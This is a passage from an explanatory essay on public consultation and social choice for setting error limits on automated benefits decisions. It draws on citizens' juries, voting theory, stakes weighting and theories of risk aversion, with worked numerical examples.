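| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The jurors' reasons help explain the pattern. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came up. An unsuccessful job applicant could use an explanation to do better next time. The juries didn't discuss benefits, but a refused benefits claimant seems closer to the job applicant, because an explanation might reveal a missing payslip.

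The choice of witnesses may have influenced the result. Jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and someone who supported stroke survivors, but in the other two scenarios they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, not from job applicants or defendants. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They conclude that rules on explanation should vary by field. The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute drew on the juries in guidance advising organisations to consider the context of each decision.

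### Recent panels

Belgium's panel met over three weekends in 2024, during the country's presidency of the Council of the EU. Bürgerrat's *Artificial intelligence discussed with wit* (2024) reports that the panel produced nine messages, the first of which was that AI should help workers, not replace them. According to Press Club Brussels, members worried about deepfakes and AI's environmental effects, which they thought EU policy didn't sufficiently address.

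The panel was not meant to change the EU's AI Act and had little chance to, because the Act's content was already settled when members presented their results in May. Missions Publiques' *Citizen Panel on Artificial Intelligence* describes the outcome as a vision of what is desirable, not a list of recommendations. Even a minister who agreed with all nine of the panel's messages could not use them to decide whether to let an AI system refuse a claim.

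Nesta, a British innovation foundation, consults small groups about specific AI tools. In sessions of about three and a half hours, participants watch videos about a tool, discuss its risks and benefits, and vote. In 2025 Nesta held sessions on Consult, which sorts responses to government consultations into themes, and Magic Notes, which summarises social workers' meetings. The results for the general public appear in Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?* and *How does the public feel about social workers using AI?*.

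| Share who agreed | Consult (144 people) | Magic Notes (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Felt positive about its use | 60% | 83% |
| Thought it would benefit the service | 67% | 86% |
| Thought benefits outweighed risks | 45% | 74% |
| Were comfortable with the level of risk | 42% | 72% |

Two-thirds of participants expected Consult to help, but fewer than half were comfortable with its risks, so an agency that asked only whether people felt positive would overestimate their tolerance. Participants liked that neither Consult nor Magic Notes made decisions, so their approval is little evidence of how they would view automated refusals. Nesta requires a new assessment if Magic Notes starts recommending or deciding who is eligible for care.

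Nesta also consulted 36 people receiving social care about Magic Notes, and 75% of them felt positive about it. It found no statistically significant differences between their votes and the public's. But with so few people in the sample, people receiving care could really be anywhere from 24 points less positive than the public to 8 points more positive. Differences were clearer in the discussions, where people receiving care more often mentioned mistakes in social workers' existing notes, and they wanted to help check the summaries.

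Both developers welcomed the recommendations. The government team behind Consult promised to test how easily people could manipulate it, and Beam, the company behind Magic Notes, is exploring a way for people to read their own notes. But both said they were already working on much of what participants wanted, so it is hard to tell how much difference the consultations made.

### Other objections

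#### Small numbers

A jury of 18 can't measure what a population accepts. In the recruitment scenario, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B, although both juries heard the same evidence. An agency that held only one jury could have reached a different conclusion depending on the city. This is a good reason not to take an exchange rate from a jury's vote. A jury can still discover an option or a harm that a later survey should include, such as Smart Check's wrongful investigations. The exchange rate leaves these out because someone can go through a distressing investigation and still get their money.

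#### Capture by the organisers

Organisers can steer participants without meaning to. Kennedy and colleagues report that the ICO was concerned that stressing AI's accuracy but not its limitations may have led the 2019 jurors to trust it more. Nesta sent its video scripts to each tool's developer and an AI expert for review. Participants' trust in the public sector to use AI responsibly rose by 11 percentage points in the Consult sessions and 12 in the Magic Notes sessions.

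This increase could mean that people learned something reassuring or that the videos were too favourable. Nesta could find out which by having critics write the risks section for half of the groups. Information from officials doesn't always persuade people, as Amsterdam's three meetings with the Participation Council showed.

#### Confident speakers

People who are used to meetings may dominate those who aren't, especially when a claimant sits opposite an official who could affect their income. The 2019 juries used small groups and anonymous electronic votes to limit this. Nesta's participants rated the quality of discussion, including whether everyone had a chance to speak, at 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5. These ratings are encouraging, but they may be inflated because participants had just enjoyed a paid event.

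#### Consultation as cover

An agency can consult people to make a decision it has already taken look legitimate. More than 100 councils were already piloting Magic Notes when Nesta asked the public about it, and several groups said the discussion should have come first. Many people seem to agree. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that in a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults, 52% wanted the public consulted before AI is introduced in public services, and only one in five would leave the decision to experts.

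Amsterdam consulted the Participation Council before piloting Smart Check. The council advised the city to abandon the system, but the city used the advice to improve it instead. The city's account now describes citizen participation as crucial to Smart Check's development. Still, the written advice recorded the Participation Council's objections, which would have been useful to city councillors if they had seen it in time. The city told councillors about the project only in March 2023, a year after the Participation Council had advised stopping it.

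Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, after an evaluation concluded that it wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city created a successor through the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), an ordinance that aims to divide the seats equally between claimants and organisations and gives members administrative support. The city's executive appoints the members and must expressly consider their advice, but doesn't have to follow it. Members of the old council may not join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes those who know most about Smart Check. The old council took several months to reach its view on that system, whereas the new one has six weeks from a request for advice, or ten with an extension, after which the executive may ignore its advice.

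## Combining different tolerances into one limit

In the invented example of 100,000 entitled applicants, the automated system saves six weeks but adds seven percentage points of wrongful refusals, so it suits only people who accept at least 1.17 points for each week saved. Suppose an agency surveys everyone and finds that non-claimants, who make up 80% of the population, accept up to 2.0 points per week, while claimants, the other 20%, accept up to 0.8. The agency must approve or reject the system for both groups, so its decision depends on how it combines their answers.

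| How the agency combines the answers | Result, in points per week | Automate? |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the whole population | 2.0 | Yes |
| Mean of the whole population | 1.76 | Yes |
| Mean of the two groups, with equal weight for each group | 1.4 | Yes |
| Mean, with each claimant counted ten times | 1.14 | No |
| The most cautious group decides | 0.8 | No |
| Both groups must agree | 2.0 and 0.8 | No |
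| No system may wrongly refuse more than 10%, then a majority vote | The system refuses 12% | No |

Researchers can choose one of these rules without meaning to. Among the Americans who answered for themselves in Dong and colleagues' first experiment, 21% were claimants, so the average of 2.4 points is close to a population mean. In the UK experiment 47% were claimants, so the average of 5 gives claimants and non-claimants nearly equal weight. The two averages therefore differ in how they weight the groups as well as in which country they describe.

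### Majority and median

If the agency holds a vote on the system, 80 people in every 100 vote for it. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions: it gives a result however people vote, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and responds to changes of mind, so that a switched vote can break a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* uses the theorem to show which conditions other rules violate. Weighted votes treat voters differently. A rule that requires two-thirds support for automation treats the options differently, which may be justified if there is good reason to presume against one of them, as a criminal court presumes innocence.

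Majority rule also leaves the fewest people on the losing side. It produces the greatest total benefit if everyone has the same amount at stake, but here the 80 voters in the majority will not receive any of the wrongful refusals.

With more than two options, the median can replace a simple vote. Suppose the limit is the share of refusals that the system may issue alone, and five people prefer shares of 0%, 10%, 20%, 60% and 100%. The median, 20%, would win a majority vote against any other share, because the three people who want 20% or less would choose it over anything higher, and the three who want 20% or more would choose it over anything lower. Nobody gains by exaggerating, either. If the person who wants 60% asked for 100%, the median would still be 20%.

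The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's favourite wins in this way under two conditions. The options must lie along one dimension, and everyone's preferences must be single-peaked, which means that people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. The second condition can fail even for a simple limit. Someone might think the worst arrangement is a hurried caseworker who approves whatever is on the screen, and so have two peaks, with a proper human decision at one end and an openly automated one at the other.

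The main objection to the median is that it does not reflect how far people's tolerances are from it. If claimants' tolerance fell from 0.8 to zero because the system had started making them homeless, the median would still be 2.0.

### When speed, access and safeguards all vary

An agency usually has to choose a whole service, with its own speed, access and safeguards. Suppose it is considering a fast plan, a simple plan with an easy application form, and a careful plan with strong safeguards. Three groups of equal size rank them as follows.

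| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who urgently need cash | Fast | Simple | Careful |
| People who struggle with forms | Simple | Careful | Fast |
| People once wrongly refused | Careful | Fast | Simple |

Two of the three groups prefer the fast plan to the simple one, two prefer the simple plan to the careful one, and two prefer the careful plan to the fast one. Each group's own ranking is consistent, but every plan loses a majority vote to another plan. Nicolas de Condorcet described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785.

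Whoever sets the order of votes can then choose the result. If people vote first between fast and simple, fast wins, then loses to careful. If they vote first between simple and careful, simple wins, then loses to fast. The plan left out of the first vote always wins, so an official who wanted the fast plan could get it by scheduling the vote between simple and careful first, even if the votes were counted honestly.

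Voting on each feature separately doesn't solve the problem. *Complexities of Majority Voting* explains that different issues are likely to have different majorities, with no single majority behind the whole set of decisions. One majority might vote for faster decisions, another for more human review and a third for a smaller budget, and the agency couldn't follow all three instructions together.

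Discussion may lead people to see a question along one shared dimension, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that evidence from polls taken before and after group discussions is consistent with this. A citizens' panel might agree, for example, that the issue is how much human review to have, while disagreeing about the amount. An agency can also settle two of the three features first, by guaranteeing a minimum level of safeguards and access, and then hold a vote on speed alone.

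### Averages and honest answers

Unlike the median, the mean reflects how strongly people differ, but the decision it supports can depend on the units. The agency could ask how many weeks people want for a point of error, instead of how many points of error they accept for a week. Non-claimants would say 0.5 weeks and claimants 1.25, which are the reciprocals of their tolerances in points per week. With equal weight for each group, the mean is 0.875 weeks per point. The system offers only 6/7, or about 0.857, so the agency should reject it, whereas by the mean of 1.4 points per week it should automate. An agency that uses a mean should calculate it both ways and treat the result as unsettled if the two disagree.

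Averaging can also give a minority less than its share of influence. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a proposal to guide self-driving cars by the average of people's ethical priorities. In the paper's model, two groups weight the features of a decision differently, and the car follows the average of their weights. The paper calculates how often the car makes the minority's choice when the groups disagree.

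Under this method, a minority has less influence the more its priorities differ from the majority's. A minority of 20% would win about 16% of disputes if the two groups' priorities were unrelated (90 degrees apart when drawn as arrows), but only about 6% if they were nearly opposite (150 degrees apart).

Those figures hold only if people answer honestly. When groups can misreport their priorities, the model sometimes has no stable outcome. Whenever it does have one of the kind Feffer and colleagues studied, the majority wins every dispute. Real groups are less uniform and less organised than those in the model, but the benefits example shows why they might exaggerate. With equal weight for each group, claimants could bring the mean below 1.17 by saying 0.3 instead of 0.8. Non-claimants could respond by saying 4, and the survey would then measure tactics instead of the groups' real views.

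One way to discourage exaggeration is to draw a person at random for each decision and follow that person's priorities. Nobody gains by lying, and a minority of 20% gets its way in 20% of disputes. This would be hard to defend for decisions about benefits, since the draw could give two identical claimants different answers. Using the median tolerance protects better against exaggeration, provided the question has only one dimension.

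### Calculating stakes weights

An agency that accepts the moral case for giving people power in proportion to their stakes still needs numbers. Let *w* be how many times it counts each claimant for every non-claimant. The weighted mean equals 1.17 when the two groups pull equally hard in opposite directions:

80 × (2.0 − 1.17) = 20 × *w* × (1.17 − 0.8)

66.4 = 7.4*w*, so *w* is about 9

Each claimant must therefore count about nine times as much as a non-claimant to bring the population mean below 1.17. In a yes-or-no vote, a weight above four would be enough, because there are four non-claimants for each claimant. The mean requires a higher weight because non-claimants are further above 1.17 than claimants are below it. If the agency averages weeks per point instead, the required weight falls to about 3.6.

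The weighted vote is closer to what Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose. The agency can estimate each side's stake to see whether claimants would win. A claimant who accepts 0.8 points of risk a week would accept 4.8 points for six weeks. The system adds seven, which leaves the claimant 2.2 points worse off. If a wrongful refusal does £5,000 of harm, that is a loss of £110. Suppose the system also saves £4 million in staff costs, or £10 for each of the 400,000 non-claimants. A claimant's stake is then 11 times a non-claimant's, and the claimants win the vote.

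The £5,000 is a guess, so the agency should check how wrong it could be without changing the result. Claimants win the vote as long as a wrongful refusal does more than about £1,800 of harm. If a pound matters three times as much to a claimant as to the average taxpayer, that threshold falls to about £600. The agency can therefore be sure of the result even if it is quite unsure about the harm. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) recommends this kind of test, in which whoever sets the weights shows whether the conclusion holds under other plausible scales. It also warns that stakes can be uncertain or impossible to compare, that people can misreport them, and that a sum of money can fail to reflect dignity, rights and irreversible harm.

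A person's stake depends on the options being compared, so Brighouse and Fleurbaey calculate the weights separately for each pair. This also prevents majority cycles, because the plan with the greater total benefit wins each comparison, and plans can always be ranked by total benefit. In the example of the fast, simple and careful plans, people once wrongly refused might lose their homes under the fast or simple plan, while the others have only small preferences. The careful plan would then beat both alternatives.

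In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) study how much worse the winner of a vote can be than the best option. If nobody knows how much voters stand to gain or lose, there is no limit, since 80 people might gain a pound each while 20 lose everything. Reweighting voters by even partly known stakes makes it possible to put a limit on the damage, so an agency doesn't need perfect measurements for weighting to be worthwhile.

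Low turnout among non-claimants can have an effect similar to official weighting. If all the claimants vote and fewer than a quarter of non-claimants do, the claimants win. But an agency shouldn't rely on this, because people with the most at stake may also have the least time to take part.

Measuring stakes in money could also give power to the wrong people. A software company bidding for a £50 million contract has a large financial stake in automation. In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) consider the related worry that weighted votes would favour the rich. They reply that the strength of an interest doesn't depend on the money involved, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. On that view, a claimant's rent can outweigh a company's profit. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some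 poor people, so an agency would be wise to exclude bidders from the vote.

### Why willingness to pay misleads

The amount people would pay for protection is a poor measure of their stakes, because it also depends on how much money they have. Suppose the agency asks people what they would pay to cut their own risk of wrongful refusal from 12% to 5%. A claimant with almost nothing to spare offers £21, and a well-paid non-claimant imagining the same situation offers £210. Dividing by the 0.07 reduction in risk gives £300 and £3,000 for each wrongful refusal avoided. If the agency took these figures literally, it would conclude that a refusal is ten times as bad for the richer person, though the claimant is the one who might not be able to pay the rent. The claimant offers less because spending more on protection would leave less for food.

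Regulators have argued about the same problem for decades when deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths. They use the value of a statistical life, which they estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If people would pay $100 each to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. Studies of the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs imply that willingness to pay for safety rises with income, as Courard-Hauri and Lauer (2012) note in *Taking “All Men Are Created Equal” Seriously*. But the US government generally uses the same value for everyone.

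Supporters of a single value think it treats people as equals and gives harm to the poor the same weight as harm to the rich. The Center for Progressive Reform's *The Backdoor Discrimination of Cost-Benefit Analysis* argues that adjusting the value would in effect discriminate against poor people and racial minorities.

The case for different values is that a single value can force poor people to buy protection they don't want. *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (Sunstein, 2023) gives an example in which poor people would pay $10 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death and rich people would pay $200, while the government uses $100 for everyone. If the government makes cars safer and buyers pay the full cost, a poor buyer may have to spend $100 on protection worth $10 to them, when they could have used the other $90 for something they needed more. But if the government pays, the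 single value gets poor people more safety at no cost to them. Sunstein concludes that whether a single value helps poor people depends on who pays.

In the earlier article *Valuing Life*, Sunstein suggested a lower value for programmes that mostly benefit the poor, but recognised that a higher one might be fairer when the people protected pay little or none of the cost. Claimants are usually in that position, because taxpayers fund caseworkers and appeals. So if claimants offer to pay little for safeguards, that is a poor reason to give them weak ones. But if the government pays for safeguards by cutting benefits, claimants might reasonably prefer the cash, and the agency should ask them directly.

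Elsewhere Sunstein argues that regulators would ideally measure welfare itself, but because this is so difficult, they should generally rely on cost-benefit analysis and adjust for welfare or distribution only in compelling cases. That may be sensible for car safety, but nearly everyone at risk in a benefits office is short of money, so those adjustments would normally be needed there.

The same problem affects voting rules that use prices. *Voting Squared* criticises majority rule for giving no extra weight to strong interests, and proposes quadratic voting, in which casting several votes costs the square of their number. Nine votes cost 81 times as much as one, which discourages people from exaggerating. If voters pay in money, claimants are at a disadvantage. If everyone instead gets 100 free credits to spend on the year's decisions, 20 claimants could each spend 81 credits on nine votes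 against the system. They would outvote 80 non-claimants who each cast two votes for it, but would each have only 19 credits left for other decisions that affect them.

### Vetoes, mixtures and floors

If the most cautious group sets the limit, the agency does not need to measure stakes, and no group has to accept a risk it rejects. But the result depends on how the agency divides people up. In Tomlinson and colleagues' survey of Universal Credit claimants, people with severe health problems were more cautious about errors than other claimants. Treating them as a separate group makes the limit stricter, and separating out those who have already lost an appeal makes it stricter again. With enough divisions, no system passes, and everyone waits eight weeks, including claimants who would gladly have accepted the faster service.

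A double majority requires support from most claimants and most non-claimants. Neither group can impose automation on the other, but when they disagree the existing service continues. If the agency already runs the automated system, non-claimants can use their veto to keep it against the wishes of claimants, whom the rule was meant to protect. An agency that adopts a double majority should therefore say in advance what happens when the groups disagree, for instance that caseworkers decide cases until both groups approve something else.

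Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study a more moderate veto. They ask which options a society should consent to, including what an automated system may do without human approval. Each person ranks the options and marks the acceptable ones. Under their version of a proportional veto, a fifth of the voters can together block roughly the fifth of the options they like least, but only if they find those options unacceptable.

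Suppose there are 11 possible limits on the share of refusals the system can issue by itself, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. Claimants want as little automation as possible. With a fifth of the votes, this minority can veto the limits it considers worst, 90% and 100%, but it can't dictate the result. If non-claimants want as much automation as possible and reject anything less, they can veto every limit from 0% to 70%, which leaves only 80%. But if they would find 30% acceptable, they can't veto it, and it remains an option.

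Whoever writes the list can also abuse this rule. An agency could add ten more limits between 90% and 100%, and claimants would use up their whole veto blocking those. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues recommend a rule under which a minority's power to block an option also depends on how many people find that option acceptable, so that a widely supported option is harder to block than an unpopular one.

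#### Mixing two systems

When no single system satisfies everyone, a mixture of systems might. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) gives the example of sending 90% of traffic to a powerful but riskier AI model and 10% to a safer one, so that everyone accepts the average risk. In the benefits example, a mixture could satisfy people who object to the total number of refusals. If the system handles a random 70% of claims, the overall rate of wrongful refusals falls from 12% to 9.9%, below a refusal line of 10%.

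Sending only some claims to the system would not satisfy claimants who think the time saved is not worth the added errors. It reduces both by the same proportion, so errors still rise by 1.17 points for each week saved. People also have reason to object if a lottery decides who faces the higher risk of refusal.

Choosing carefully which claims the system decides works better. Suppose the system may approve claims but not refuse them, and it approves 60% of entitled claims in two weeks. Caseworkers handle the rest in the usual eight weeks and make no more wrongful refusals than before. The average wait for entitled claims falls by 3.6 weeks, so both groups should accept this arrangement unless the system makes too many wrongful payments. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues think society shouldn't consent to a disputed option when a clearly better one is available. An agency should look for such an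 option before it argues about how to count votes.

#### A floor and then a vote

Another approach is to set a minimum level of protection and let a majority choose among the systems that meet it. If no system may wrongly refuse more than 10% of entitled people, the agency must reject the current system, which wrongly refuses 12%. If the supplier cuts that rate to 9% at the same speed, the system adds four percentage points of wrongful refusals for the six weeks it saves, or 0.67 points a week, and even the claimants accept it. The minimum also guards against a mistake in the weights. *The Axiom of Consent* points out that weighting people by their stakes doesn't replace such constraints.

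One objection is that people would then argue over where to set the floor. If the maximum were 15% instead of 10%, the system that claimants rejected would pass. The floor therefore needs its own rule, and the group that bears the refusals has the best claim to set it. The agency could ask each claimant for the highest rate they would accept and use the median, which claimants can't easily manipulate. Non-claimants would still control the budget, so they could make the floor expensive to meet, but they couldn't vote to ignore it.

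### When claimants disagree or expect too little

So far all claimants have had the same tolerance. Suppose instead that 60% of them accept 1.2 points a week and 40% accept only 0.2. Their mean is still 0.8, so an agency that averages their answers should reject the system. But in a vote, 60% of claimants would support the system, and it would meet even the double-majority requirement. "What claimants want" depends on how the agency combines their answers, as it does for the whole population.

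Real claimants probably disagree more than this, since individual answers in Dong and colleagues' experiments varied much more than the two groups' averages. Letting each claimant choose would avoid some of these conflicts, but the agency would still need a limit for people who don't choose. Before giving claimants a veto, the agency should find out who the cautious 40% are. If they are mostly people who can't easily appeal, a majority of claimants could vote to remove protection from those who need it most.

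Claimants may also have become used to bad service. Someone who has always waited three months may see little value in saving six weeks, and someone who expects to be refused anyway may not mind a higher error rate. The first attitude lowers the exchange rate and the second raises it, so an agency can't correct for them with a simple adjustment. Brighouse and Fleurbaey base stakes on people's interests, so claimants with low expectations would keep their full weight, but their votes could still reflect those expectations.

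Overruling claimants would be a poor remedy, since officials would be replacing claimants' judgment with their own. The agency can instead describe a good service, or let people try one, and then ask again. It could also compare their answers with those from areas where the service is better. If people there are much less tolerant of errors, low expectations may explain part of the tolerance elsewhere.

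### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* that unanimous agreement can be worthless, so an agency may still have a problem even if everyone wants a system. Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, which holds that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. Mongin objects that people can reach the same preference for reasons that contradict each other, which he calls spurious unanimity.

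In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some think the country's traditions are backward and expect the bridge to bring enough trade to end them. The others love those traditions and expect too little trade to threaten them. One group must be wrong about the bridge's effects and will regret the bridge once it is built.

The same thing could happen with the automated system. Suppose claimants believe that it adds only four points of wrongful refusals, while non-claimants believe it adds 11. Since the system saves six weeks, that is 0.67 points per week for claimants, who accept up to 0.8, and 1.83 for non-claimants, who accept up to 2.0. Everyone votes for the system, because their errors about the facts hide their difference in values. Then an audit finds that the system adds seven points, and every claimant turns against it.

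Beliefs can even be opposite. Suppose taxpayers want a stricter system and think there is an 80% chance that this one is stricter than caseworkers, while claimants want a more lenient one and think there is an 80% chance that it is more lenient. Give each group +1 for the result it wants and −1 for the other:

taxpayers: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6

claimants: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = +0.6

Both groups favour the system, but they could not both favour it if they agreed on how likely it was to be stricter, whatever that likelihood was.

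Mongin claims only that the agreement gives the agency no reason to accept a system in such a case, not that the agency should reject it. He also separates preferences from votes. A decision can be democratically legitimate because people voted for it, even if their reasons conflict. Such a vote gives an agency a mandate, but probably a short one, since support may collapse when the first error figures come out. The remedy is to give everyone the same independent figures before asking whether they want the system, and to record what they believe about it along with their answers.

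Agreement about facts can also mislead. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn that contains very few white ones. Anyone who draws a white ball will think the other person probably didn't. If both say that probably exactly one white ball was drawn, an observer who knows the set-up should conclude that both drew white. Similarly, two benefits offices might each find a rare fault in their own files and tell the ministry that the fault is probably confined to one office. A ministry that averaged these matching but mistaken opinions would miss a correlated error that it could have found by asking each office what it had seen.

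## Combining different attitudes to risk itself

Two people can agree on how bad every outcome is and how likely it is, and still disagree about whether to take a gamble. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022) gives a medical example. One treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years. The other has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years and otherwise has no effect on lifespan, so the average loss is 1.8 years. A patient who values every year equally and cares only about the average will choose the second treatment. Another patient who also values every year equally may choose the first to rule out losing 18 years, and neither patient seems irrational.

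An exchange rate mixes a person's attitude to risk itself with the other reasons for their answer. A claimant who won't accept a seven-point rise in wrongful refusals to save six weeks may think a refusal is terrible, or may dislike risking the rent money. For a single claim, the agency hardly needs to know which. But a system that handles 100,000 claims can also go wrong in all of them at once, and the agency has to decide how cautious to be about that.

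### Expected utility and Harsanyi's theorem

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. In this theory, each possible outcome has a number, called its utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Under the theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

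The theory can explain some caution. *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) compares a certain £100 with a 50% chance of £300, which is worth £150 on average. Someone short of money may benefit more from the first £100 than from the next £200, in which case the certain £100 has the higher expected utility. But if utility measures how good an outcome is, the theory allows no further caution, so a patient who values every year equally would have to choose the second treatment.

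In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi used this theory to derive a rule for combining people's preferences. His aggregation theorem assumes that:

- each person's preferences follow expected utility theory
- society's preferences follow it too, using the same probabilities
- society prefers any option that everyone prefers.

Society must therefore rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (Nebel, 2020) gives an example that helps explain why. One policy gives two people 3 units of wellbeing each. Another gives 8 units to one of them, chosen by a fair coin toss, and nothing to the other. Both people prefer the second policy, since each expects 4 units from it. A society that dislikes inequality might prefer the first, but it would then be overruling both of them. Any rule other than a weighted sum will, in some case, overrule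 a preference that everyone shares.

According to Mongin (1994), Harsanyi considered the theorem's philosophical assumptions "almost trivial". Its conclusion is also limited, because it doesn't supply the weights an agency would need to decide how much more claimants should count than taxpayers. It also doesn't show that the utilities measure wellbeing. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* notes that the philosopher John Broome calls this gap the "standard objection". The utilities represent people's choices between gambles, so if two claimants benefit equally from money but one is more cautious, their utilities will differ even though their wellbeing doesn't.

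### Giving worse outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that a rational person may be more cautious than expected utility theory allows. In Buchak's theory, people maximise risk-weighted expected utility, which adds a function *r* for their attitude to risk. With two possible outcomes, the value of a gamble is:

utility of the worse outcome + *r*(*p*) × (utility of the better outcome − utility of the worse outcome)

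Here *p* is the probability of the better outcome. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, uses *r*(*p*) = *p*² as an example of a cautious attitude. With this attitude, the second medical treatment is worth −18 + 0.9² × 18 = −3.42 years, which is worse than losing two years for certain. A gamble's value under this rule is the average result we would get by taking it twice and keeping the worse outcome.

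### One fault in every file

Suppose 100,000 entitled people apply each year, and caseworkers have a 12% chance of wrongly refusing each one. On average, they will wrongly refuse 12,000 people a year. If their mistakes are independent, so one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the standard deviation is √(100,000 × 0.12 × 0.88), or about 103, and the total will almost always be within about 300 of 12,000.

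A new system might replace them. There is a 90% chance that it works properly and wrongly refuses 5% of entitled people, and a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault and wrongly refuses 75%. Its average error rate is also 12% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 75%), so each entitled applicant faces a 12% risk under the new system or the old one. But with the new system, the agency will have either about 5,000 wrongful refusals or about 75,000, not about 12,000.

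If the agency cares only about the average number of correct decisions, the two options tie at 88,000. If it applies *r*(*p*) = *p*² to the total, they don't:

system: 25,000 + 0.9² × (95,000 − 25,000) = 25,000 + 56,700 = 81,700

caseworkers: about 88,000

The caseworkers lose only about 60 points to the weighting, because their total hardly varies.

A survey that asks people about their own claims can't detect this difference. If a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrongful refusal as 0, a claimant with the same cautious attitude scores both options at 0.88², or about 0.77. The exchange rates that Dong and colleagues measured have this limitation, because their questions gave an error rate without specifying whether the errors would occur separately or together.

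The agency's caution can even conflict with what every claimant wants. Suppose the supplier reduces the error rate of the working system from 5% to 4%. Each person's risk falls to 11.1%, so everyone who considers only their own claim prefers the system to the caseworkers, but the system's score for the total rises only to 82,510. Nebel describes this kind of caution as aversion to risks "faced by society but not by any individual".

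Even a system that made no mistakes when it worked properly would score only 85,750. To match the caseworkers, the supplier would do better to reduce the chance of a hidden fault from 10% to about 5%. The agency could also limit how many people a fault can affect, for instance by releasing the system in stages.

It isn't obvious that the agency should be so cautious. The 75,000 refusals in a bad year might harm each victim more than the 12,000 in an ordinary one, but expected utility theory could account for that without any special caution. For example, an appeals office that can hear 15,000 cases a year could correct all the caseworkers' mistakes within a year but would need five years to correct the system's. However, an agency may be able to find one shared fault and reverse all its effects together, while 12,000 unrelated mistakes must be corrected separately. The agency should therefore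 estimate how long victims would wait under each option before it adds any extra weight for risk.

#### Equality can favour the system

Concern about equality can point the other way. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, defends two-step criteria. For each possible result, we find the level of wellbeing that would be just as good if everyone had it. Then we average those levels across the possible results. Suppose that a result in which a share *s* of people get correct decisions is as good as giving everyone a wellbeing of *s*². The caseworkers score 0.88², or 0.774, while the system scores 0.9 × 0.95² + 0.1 × 0.25², or 0.819. The system scores higher because applicants are more likely to get the same outcome as each other, even when that outcome is a refusal.

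The table multiplies the scores by 100,000 to make them easier to compare.

| What the agency adds up | Caseworkers | System |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct decisions | 88,000 | 88,000 |
| Each person's own risk-weighted score | 77,440 | 77,440 |
| Risk-weighted score for the total | About 87,940 | 81,700 |
| Average score after a penalty for inequality | 77,440 | 81,850 |

An agency that just says it is "being careful" could mean either of the last two rows, which favour opposite options.

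### One claim or the whole caseload

Thoma asks on whose behalf an automated system takes risks, and calls this the moral proxy problem. The system could stand in for a low-level agent, such as the person who used to make the decision, or for a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls thousands of decisions at once.

In one of Thoma's examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an equal chance of saving three people or nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But a designer has to set a rule for, say, 100 independent emergencies. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Caution looks unreasonable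 from the designer's position, so Thoma concludes that high-level agents like the designer should be neutral about risk in each case.

Thoma's conclusion depends on an explicit assumption of independence. If all 100 rescue teams relied on the same faulty map, the bold rule might save 300 people or nobody, with an equal chance of each. The designer would then face the coordinator's gamble at 100 times the scale. A ministry that runs one program on 100,000 claims is in a similar position. Waiting for good years to balance bad ones doesn't help much either. If each year brings a new 10% chance of a hidden fault, the chance of at least one disastrous year in ten is about 65%.

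Thoma thinks both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. Acting for low-level agents respects reasonable disagreement about risk, but almost certainly produces worse results overall when the risks are independent. Acting for high-level agents improves the overall results, but lets governments and companies impose one attitude to risk on decisions that individuals used to make. The choice also affects who is responsible, because it seems unfair to blame a caseworker for a refusal that makes sense only as part of a policy for the whole caseload.

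Benefits decisions don't fit the two categories perfectly. The low-level agent is the caseworker, who may decide hundreds of similar claims a year. Unlike a rescue coordinator, the caseworker therefore has some reason to be risk-neutral about each one. The claimant has only one claim, so can't average the risk over many, but is not the agent at either level.

### When everyone's choice is sure to turn out worse

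The agency might instead follow claimants' own attitudes to risk. In 2020 Simon Blessenohl showed that this can force the agency to choose between an option that everyone likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse.

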